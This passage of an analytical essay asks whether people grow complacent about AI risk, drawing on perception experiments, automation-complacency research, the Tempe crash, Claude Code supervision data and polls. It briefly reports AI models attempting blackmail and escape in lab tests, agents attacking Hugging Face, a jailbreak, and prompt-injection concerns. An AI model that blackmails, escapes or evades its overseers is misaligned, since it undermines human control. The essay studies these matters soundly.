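*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that suggests the opposite. The researchers showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made the blue ones rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers had told students that blue dots would become rarer, or had paid them to be consistent.

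The same thing happened with judgements more closely related to danger. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see a threat in more neutral ones. When unethical research proposals became rare, participants rejected borderline proposals that they would have approved before. If people treat AI this way, they won't relax when serious incidents become less common, because they will start to treat smaller faults as serious. If a company halves its incidents, its critics may be no happier.

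When Levari and colleagues instead made blue dots more common, participants called fewer dots blue. This fits Alexander's prediction rather well. If models cheat or deceive more often as companies deploy more of them, people may call only worse and worse cases "dangerous."

Feedback can reverse the way people's judgments shift when targets become rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online with and without feedback. Without it, participants again widened their idea of blue as blue dots became rare. When they learned after every dot whether they had been correct, they narrowed it. The researchers explain that when targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, and people who see those mistakes try to make fewer of them. Earlier studies found the same narrowing in simulated airport screening,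 where people missed more guns and knives when few bags contained any.

Differences in feedback may partly reconcile the two lines of research. People who repeatedly learn that their alarms were false should become harder to alarm, as the Lemoine effect predicts, while people who judge AI incidents without ever learning the answer could become easier to alarm. In debates about AI, a prediction of disaster this year fails publicly, but the mistake of dismissing a hidden flaw in a model may not come to light for years. This lopsided feedback would push people towards dismissing too much. None of these experiments involved a real threat, though, and judging dots is very different from deciding whether to release a model.

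### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 shows how an early alarm affects a later one. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version. In the announcement, quoted in Shibuya's *GPT-2* (2022), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and described the release of a much smaller model as an experiment in responsible disclosure. The press shortened this to "too dangerous to release". OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

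According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers thought OpenAI's caution about releasing GPT-2 was wise, while others dismissed it. The warning was at least premature, because GPT-2 was soon weak compared with its successors. But it was partly right, since OpenAI had worried about machine-written fake news and people later used language models to produce it. Many people instead remembered the quiet release of the full model.

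In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair the flaws first. Critics immediately brought up GPT-2. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus points out that several people behind the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic. He accuses them of using the same tactic, "Scare, hype, release," for seven years.

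On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company kept Mythos 5, released alongside it, for partners it had already vetted. That day the user AbuAssar posted Shibuya's old article about GPT-2 on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter thought caution had been more reasonable in 2019 than in 2026, because nobody in 2019 knew what fluent machine text would do, and called the Mythos warning a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as genuine, and the next reply began by calling it almost impossible.

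Marcus reasonably questions the motive behind such warnings, since a company that calls its product frighteningly powerful is also praising it, and listeners should discount the claim. But they can check a claim about software flaws much more easily than one about the future of fake news. The Decoder cites thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers as a kind of evidence OpenAI did not have in 2019. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS, grants that the publicity charge may be partly true, but notes that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute supported Anthropic's account of the model's abilities. The 2019 case makes it reasonable to ask for such evidence, but does not justify ignoring it.

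The US government also responded to the warning. Three days after the June release, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both models and called the order a misunderstanding, as Pearl (2026) reports in *Class of AI Models Hyped as Scarily Powerful Apparently Scared the Government*. Techdirt traces the order to a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had reported to the government.

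The GPT-2 episode made some commentators more cynical, but officials still took much stronger action in 2026 than anyone took in 2019. This is evidence against a strict version of the Lemoine effect. It doesn't rule out a milder version, because the government acted on a danger it already understood, foreigners misusing a powerful tool. Nobody switched off a model out of concern that it might pursue goals of its own, which is the warning Yudkowsky and Soares most want people to heed.

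### What a warning shot could achieve

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is a harmful but survivable incident that could prompt people to take larger dangers seriously. Many people who expect society to manage AI's risks are counting on one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that if weaker systems try to gain power in ways their makers didn't intend, the failures could attract attention, research and caution before much stronger systems exist. He also warns that companies might recognise a problem without solving it. They might patch the visible fault with a method that fails on later models, or go ahead because their rivals will.

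In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even the recognition will come. They list incidents up to August 2025, including models that tried to blackmail their operators or escape in laboratory tests, and describe the world's response as a collective shrug. They don't expect danger to grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no moderate but frightening event. And an AI able to defeat humanity wouldn't reveal its plans with a clumsy first attempt.

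A survivable disaster would probably involve a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. The AI companies might respond that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. The reasoning in Bostrom's story about driverless cars is similar.

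Real shocks have had similarly mixed results. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, an American admiral called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public was frightened, Congress poured money into science and education, and the United States raced harder. Before COVID-19, experts had warned about laboratory leaks and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such work had caused the pandemic should have been enough to stop the riskiest research, but that it was continuing largely unfettered as of August 2025.

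People also learn little from a failure they don't understand. After a fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to particular wires, a leaking coolant line and the pure oxygen in the cabin, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies can't do anything comparable, because nobody can explain in that detail why a model misbehaved. Instead, the companies retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The contrast is fair, though it perhaps gives NASA too much credit, since NASA understood the problems with its O-rings fairly well by 1985 and still launched *Challenger*.

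Yudkowsky and Soares's case against warning shots is strongest for an AI that hides its intentions until it can win. It is weaker if dangerous systems arrive gradually and make mistakes, as the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did. They also allow that a small disaster could produce a very large response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Similarly, a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had a plan for one ready.

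Florida's insurers ignored Karen Clark's warnings until Hurricane Andrew, but her method of modelling the risk already existed when they wanted it. This is an argument for warning early, even if the warner loses some credibility.

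## Complacency among people who supervise reliable AI

Automated systems often fail without warning, so the people supervising them have to notice the fault themselves. People tend to get worse at this when a system has worked well for a long time. Psychologists call this decline in monitoring *automation complacency*. The term describes how people behave, not how they feel.

People check reliable AI less partly because checking takes time. Suppose an office worker needs three minutes to check a document drafted by an AI, and an error she misses takes her an hour to fix later. If one draft in ten contains an error, a check saves her six minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If one draft in 100 contains an error, a check saves her only 36 seconds on average, and she would do better to send the drafts unread.

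This is rational if her figures are right. But a rare error might do far more harm than the loss of an hour, and most people who learn from their own experience will never have seen one. The harm may also fall on someone else, in which case her calculation leaves out most of it.

Attention is also limited, even in people who intend to keep watching. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After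 about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied.

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very well, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that participants with other tasks became complacent because those tasks drew their attention away from the part of the job that seemed not to need it. Someone who answers emails while an AI agent works is in much the same position.

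The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't by itself show that people watch a better machine less. Other research suggests they do. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed that research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB concluded that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure.

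Complacency can cancel out much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a system fails once in 100 tasks and its supervisors catch 90 per cent of the failures. In 100,000 tasks it fails 1,000 times, and 100 failures get through. Its replacement fails once in 1,000 tasks, but the supervisors have relaxed and now catch only 20 per cent of the failures. In the same number of tasks it fails 100 times, and 80 failures get through. The replacement is ten times as reliable, but uncaught failures have fallen by only a fifth. If the supervisors had still caught half, 50 would have got through. A more reliable machine usually still reduces the number of uncaught failures, but by less than its failure rate suggests.

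In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both novices and experts become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevent *automation bias*, in which people rely too heavily on an imperfect decision aid. People may overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or follow advice that is wrong. This bias affects teams as well as individuals. So the engineers who build AI systems probably can't count on their expertise to keep them alert, and a second reviewer may help less than a company expects.

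### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification changed between vehicle, unknown object and cyclist, and with each change the software ignored her previous positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It identified the collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's design then delayed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false, and otherwise relied on the operator to act.

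The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB investigators found from the cabin video that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

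The operator had completed Uber's three-week training course and had since travelled the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. By the rule of three, 73 trips without a crash are compatible with a crash rate as high as 4 per cent per trip, but they can easily feel like proof that the car is safe.

The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. In the laboratory experiment, participants whose only task was monitoring stayed alert, but the operator, who had little to do except monitor, gave herself something else to do. Half-hour simulator sessions can't reproduce the boredom of doing the same job for nine months.

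The crash is weaker evidence of complacency than it first appears. The operator put her phone in place at the start of the trip, against company rules, but someone might do that out of boredom without having decided that the car was safe. It is also hard to say how unusual she was among Uber's 254 operators in Tempe, because supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos. The NTSB had found inattention and overreliance on automation in two other crashes of partly self-driving cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. But crash investigations, like the shuttle inquiries, leave out the times when nothing went wrong.

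Before the crash, Uber had also removed several precautions that could have made up for an inattentive operator. Until about five months earlier, two people had ridden in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber gave both jobs to one person after it installed a tablet that made note-taking easier. Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that this braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles (16 km) per hour in the other three.

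The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture for Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. It didn't find that Uber dropped these precautions because the cars had a good record. The company disabled the braking mainly because the two systems' radars could interfere, and it had a practical reason to think one operator could do both jobs. The Tempe crash therefore supports the idea that an individual supervisor relaxes, but gives little support to the idea that an organisation weakens its safeguards because of past success.

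When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. It also installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber had already banned phones before the crash, but the cameras made the ban much harder to ignore.

### How experienced users supervise AI agents

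Someone who runs a coding agent has a job rather like the test-car operator's, though she can usually undo the damage. She also gains experience quickly. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its tool for writing software, and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how Claude Code users change their supervision as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so the rise in automatic approval may not be a sign of complacency. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of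 turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* offers a less generous reading, that experienced users hand over a lot of control but don't intervene much more often.

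Anthropic's explanation is plausible because people can approve an action without checking it. In the experiment by Vance and colleagues, students who saw permission warnings every weekday ended up accepting many that the researchers had told them to reject. A programmer who has clicked "yes" to hundreds of harmless requests may hardly read the next one. She loses little by turning the requests off, and may gain by spending that time testing the finished program.

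But the interruptions give little sign that users are catching dangerous actions. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In the largest group, 32 per cent, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections. Another 17 per cent stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had already got the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may well have prevented harm. Still, a user who is good at keeping an agent on task can fail to notice that it has deleted another team's files.

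Anthropic gives other possible reasons for the figures. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning, in which case some of the rise comes from less trusting users dropping out.

To tell complacency from better supervision, researchers would need to measure the share of failures that people catch, as Parasuraman and colleagues did. They could plant faults in an agent's work and compare new users with experienced ones. If the experienced users approved fewer steps but found just as many faults, Anthropic's explanation would be right. Counting interruptions can't settle the question, because a user who misses a fault has no reason to interrupt.

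A falling rate of intervention is similarly ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An agent that succeeds more often needs less correction, so at least part of this fall was reasonable. The staff might also have been watching less closely, but these figures can't show whether they were.

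Anthropic also studied agents that customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users may also give agents more of the complex tasks. If the first explanation is right, supervision can weaken on difficult work even when people are no less worried about it.

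The stakes in most of this work are still low. Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, and that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The same habits would matter more in a hospital or a bank, where mistakes would be harder to undo and to detect. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but someone checking an agent's legal advice may need to know as much law as writing it required.

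Claude provides some of the missing supervision by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the model detects its own uncertainty but not when it is confidently wrong, and they would be a poor safeguard against a model trying to avoid attention.

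### What employees and students report

Surveys of people who have recently started using AI show mixed changes in trust rather than steady growth. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) surveyed employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, and analysed the answers of 124 people.

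After using Copilot, employees worried less about its accuracy and about privacy but more about jobs and skills, so their concern shifted rather than rising or falling overall. They also found it less useful than they had expected, and their trust in it barely changed.

Someone who worries that an AI will get a figure wrong has a reason to check it, but worrying about losing her job to AI gives her no particular reason to do so. If the change in North Carolina is typical, people could stay just as worried about AI overall while losing the worry about mistakes that makes them check its work. This could easily go unnoticed in national opinion polls, since their questions are mostly about AI in general.

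The survey can't show that experience with Copilot caused the change, because all the employees had also received training on how to use it, including on privacy and security. The department had told them to avoid risky uses and to review everything Copilot produced. They may have worried less about accuracy because they had learned to check for errors, which would be a good reason to worry less. Shoghli and colleagues measured attitudes, so their results don't show whether employees checked Copilot's output more or less.

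They also sorted the employees into three groups by their attitudes before the trial. By the end, 40 per cent of the initial sceptics had become cautiously positive, and 68 per cent of the initial enthusiasts had become less enthusiastic. Some of this movement was to be expected even if the trial had no effect, because people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give more moderate ones in the next. The shifts therefore don't by themselves show that experience corrects excessive fear and excessive hope.

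A small German study suggests that people can rely on AI more while feeling less able to check it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and academic staff at one institute over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4 to 95.7 per cent, while participants became less confident that they could prove answers to difficult and complex problems were correct.

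Hümmer and colleagues also gave participants four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Accuracy fell from 95.2 per cent on the easiest to 47.8 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share of participants who believed their answer was right exceeded the share who were right by 34.6 percentage points.

These figures are only suggestive. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so the 52.4 per cent in the first survey was 11 people. The participants weren't all the same from one survey to the next, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. The study also had no group that went without AI, so it can't show that using AI made anyone worse at judging answers.

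If the pattern holds up in larger studies, though, habituation may not fully explain it. Habituated users would check less because they had stopped expecting errors, but these participants used AI more even as they increasingly doubted that they could verify its answers. Giving them a better way to check would probably help more than warning them about AI mistakes.

### When nobody has attacked yet

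A safety record is especially unreliable when the danger comes from an attacker, because an attacker, unlike a mechanical fault, can wait until a company's AI agent has access to something worth stealing. The agent may have a long record of trouble-free work simply because nobody has tried to turn it against its owner.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's normalization of deviance to this problem in a late 2025 essay. He argues that companies have come to treat the output of language models as reliable, although nobody has shown that models will consistently follow their instructions, particularly when an attacker is involved. Companies let this output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time they relax or remove human oversight because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack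 for good security.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a comment on the essay, Willison (2025) says he had long worried about the same thing. He is particularly concerned about prompt injection through hidden instructions. As of December 2025, he knew of no headline-grabbing case in which this had caused real economic harm, and he wondered whether anyone would care about the weakness until one occurred.

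Rehberger's reasoning is sound, since 1,000 sessions without an attacker are weak evidence about a session with one. His claim that companies are relaxing their oversight is an informed observation rather than a measurement. Anthropic's data partly support it, since experienced users automatically approve more actions. But Anthropic also found apparent safeguards around most of its customers' agents, so oversight hasn't disappeared.

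The comparison with NASA is also a little loose, because many companies that use AI agents never had a written standard to waive. They may have started with weak precautions because they wanted the product quickly. In that case, the agents' good record didn't weaken the precautions, though it may have made them harder to strengthen.

### Whether trust passes to the next model

The argument from habituation also depends on people remaining less vigilant when a more capable successor replaces the system they know. There is much less evidence for this than for people becoming less vigilant about a familiar system. Parasuraman and colleagues varied the reliability of one automatic routine but didn't replace it with a more powerful one. In Anthropic's data, the users, the tasks and the rest of the software change along with the models, so the effect of a new model is hard to isolate.

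A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether people carry their trust in one AI model over to the next. Researchers could have one group work with a model until they checked its work less, then switch them to a new model and plant errors in the new model's work. A second group, with the same amount of practice at the task but none with the old model, would start on the new one. If the first group missed more errors, its members had carried their trust over. The researchers could also tell only some participants about the switch, or give the new model wider permissions to see whether people became more careful when more was at stake.

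Anthropic's figures on its longest uninterrupted turns offer an indirect clue. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. The figure should have dipped after each release if users had returned to close supervision, or jumped if they had simply responded to greater ability. A smooth rise is roughly what one would expect if users kept the trust they had built up and continued to add to it.

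Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Users may have attempted more ambitious tasks, and the product itself was improving. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the change concerns a small number of extreme cases. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users joined. Each new model was a modest improvement from the same company under the same brand, so the figures can't show how people would treat a model that was much more capable than the last.

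Anthropic's staff relaxed their oversight of Mythos Preview as it proved reliable. This is weak evidence that people base at least some of their trust in a new model on its own record, rather than transferring all of it automatically from earlier models, though that trust may form quickly. But this is little reassurance, because a few weeks of ordinary work would reveal only common faults.

In the flight-simulator experiment, people whose automatic routine kept changing between low and high reliability stayed better at catching its failures. This gives some reason to think that a noticeable change could restore attention, so a successor that made obvious mistakes in its first week might put its users back on guard. The successor that matters most for the argument from habituation, though, would handle everyday work better than the old model and be more dangerous only in situations that its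 users hadn't yet met.

Trust can also carry over without anyone making a judgement about the new model. If a programmer sets her coding tool to approve every action and the developer later replaces the model behind it, the setting may stay on. A company that stopped reviewing an agent's work might still not review it after an upgrade, because nobody has the job of reconsidering that decision.

Relaxed users would also be slow to notice that a new model was worse. Suppose an AI produces 100 documents a day, with one error in every 1,000, and its user has come to check only five a day. An upgrade then doubles the error rate to two in 1,000. She would find an error about every five days if she still checked everything, but at five checks a day she would find one about every 100 working days, or roughly five months. By then the AI would have produced 10,000 documents, about 20 of them with errors,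 and the developer might well have replaced the model again.

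## What surveys show about worry as AI use grows

Opinion polls can track alarm, but they measure vigilance poorly. If the second premise of the argument from habituation is right, worry should fall as AI use spreads.

*AGI imagined* (Zilberman, 2026) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with mental abilities at least equal to a human's. Zilberman predicts that the public will see less risk in AI as it becomes familiar and institutions adopt it. The paper treats this decline as useful because it would give society a basis for granting AI more autonomy. Bostrom's scenario has much the same steps but ends in catastrophe.

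AI companies that release their models gradually rely on a different prediction. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people time to "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI and to put regulation in place while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's apparent power called for. The company now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

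If OpenAI is right, contact with AI should teach people what to fear, but not necessarily make them worry more. Someone who used to fear that her chatbot was conscious, and now fears that it will get a drug dose wrong, has learned something useful and may be calmer overall. The case for gradual release depends on people's fears becoming more accurate, so a rise or fall in worry wouldn't prove or refute it.

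Small steps also don't help society adjust if the next one comes before anyone has learned from the last. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objects that OpenAI's argument, as written, doesn't support AI research at full speed. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, which is close to the fourth premise of the argument from habituation.

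Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) gives another reason to doubt that people will stay calm. It argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would not act to prevent a bloody revolution. Schubert calls this error *sleepwalk bias* and suggests that it arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because people confuse predictions with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

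The habituation argument extends a trend in this way, so Schubert's criticism applies to it. But Schubert chose his own examples, and a fair test would need a list of predictions drawn up in advance, including ignored warnings like those about leaded petrol. Schubert also thinks sleepwalking is more likely when people can't see a disaster coming in time or can't do much about it. An AI that hides its intentions would be hard to see coming, and a company that fears its rivals may feel unable to act.

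### Growing calm until 2025, then a reversal

Americans have been using AI more. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used it in everyday life fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent that November. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a large rise in chatbot use since the summer of 2024. The size of that rise is uncertain because Pew changed its question, which it had previously asked only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots.

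The longest of these opinion trends comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who answered "more harm" fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, as habituation predicts, but rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years. It then fell from 31 to 27 per cent in 2026, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

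In 2025, these figures could have seemed like good evidence for habituation. One year's reversal doesn't establish the opposite, but other pollsters found similar changes. Quinnipiac University phoned 1,562 adults in April 2025 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and 1,397 in March 2026 for its 2026 poll of the same name. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares 4,767 people surveyed in November 2024 with 5,154 surveyed between 5 July and 1 August 2026. It used an online quota sample, which is usually less reliable than a random one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a shorter period, with about 1,300 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 and again in June and July.

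| What respondents said | Earlier | Later | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University |
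| I feel angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (summer 2026) | Rutgers |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% (early 2026) | 39% (summer 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (early 2026) | 68% (summer 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Both Annenberg changes are small enough to be due to chance. The other rises are larger, but they don't all mean that calm people became worried. In Quinnipiac's question about daily life, "more harm" gained 11 points while "more good" lost only four. The other seven came from a drop in the share with no opinion, so much of the change may come from undecided people making up their minds. Anger is also different from worry, since an illustrator may be furious that a company trained a model on her drawings but not think the model is dangerous. Rutgers reports that half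 of Americans were worried about AI in 2026 but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Some of the change in attitudes probably has little to do with using AI. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans, while the national figure stayed at about 46 per cent. Democrats and Republicans are unlikely to have had such opposite experiences with chatbots, so politics is a better explanation.

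People have also become more impressed by AI while liking it less. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the change was towards saying AI does about as well as a person. In Bostrom's scenario, people feel safer as they see the machines improve, but Americans seem to have noticed the improvement without feeling safer, at least in 2026.

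### Calm users in a worried population

People who use AI regularly worry less about its overall effect than other people do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 40 per cent of light users and 54 per cent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Frequent users also trust AI more. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 43 per cent of people who used AI very often thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 11 per cent of people who never used it.

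This may look like habituation, but a comparison of users with non-users can't show that using AI changed anyone's mind. Nor can it show which way the whole population is moving. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and 400 of them use AI. Over a year, 300 more start using it, while bad news about jobs makes everyone more worried:

| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users | Total worried |
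|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 | 160 (40%) | 600 | 300 (50%) | 460 (46%) |
| Second year | 700 | 385 (55%) | 300 | 195 (65%) | 580 (58%) |

Worry is ten points lower among users than non-users in both years, but total worry rises by 12 points. This could happen even if taking up AI causes the ten-point difference. In that case, without the bad news, the spread of AI would have reduced the number of worried people from 460 to 430. The town's opinion polls would show only a rise in worry, even though habituation was real.

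The same table could appear if using AI had no effect on worry, because the 300 new users might already have been less worried than the other non-users. To tell the two explanations apart, a pollster would have to question people before and after they started using AI, and compare them with people who didn't start.

People who give up AI can also skew comparisons of users and non-users over time. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who said they hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Negative expectations rose from 46 to 54 per cent among non-users, but fell from 47 to 40 per cent among light users and from 34 to 29 per cent among heavy users. If some disenchanted users had stopped using AI, that could have raised the negative share among non-users and lowered it among the remaining users, even if nobody's opinion of AI changed between the surveys. With only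 195 non-users in the first survey and 253 in the second, the change among them could also be chance.

Small changes in AI use would have little effect on national opinion. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent in a year, while trust in AI's information hardly moved. In the 2025 poll, 21 per cent of those who rarely used AI said they trusted its information most or almost all of the time. If six in every 100 Americans had gone from never using AI to using it rarely, and had become as trusting as other rare users, national trust would have risen by only 0.6 percentage points. An ordinary poll would not detect a rise that small, so the lack of a measured change in trust is weak evidence against habituation.

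Heavy users worry less than non-users about some harms from AI, but not others. In Annenberg's summer survey, they were much less likely than non-users to expect harm to education (31 against 49 per cent), but about equally likely to expect harm to jobs (57 against 58) and to privacy (69 against 68). Rutgers found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, hardly fewer than among Americans in general. Someone who uses a chatbot may see that it can help her daughter with algebra, but she learns little from using it about what the company does with the conversation.

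Knowing about AI may also have a different effect from using it. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited about AI (44 per cent compared with 12 per cent). Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, cite an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

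These people were rating their own knowledge, though, which is a doubtful measure. Rutgers gave respondents 12 statements about AI and asked which were accurate. Daily users got 49 per cent right, and the whole sample got 48 per cent. Yet 82 per cent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of everyone. Daily users were hardly better informed, at least on these statements, which is some evidence against the view that contact with AI teaches people about it.

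Li and colleagues tested more directly whether people recognise the ways AI can fail. They showed 960 Americans scenarios, based on reported incidents, in which a fictional chatbot failed. In one, a user asks for African countries that start with "K" and the chatbot doesn't name Kenya. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in what a chatbot writes, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, in how a company designs or releases its system, such as improper data collection.

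People probably do learn from using AI, but mainly about failures they can see on the screen. Gradual release should therefore work fairly well against made-up legal citations but badly against hidden goals.

### Following the same people

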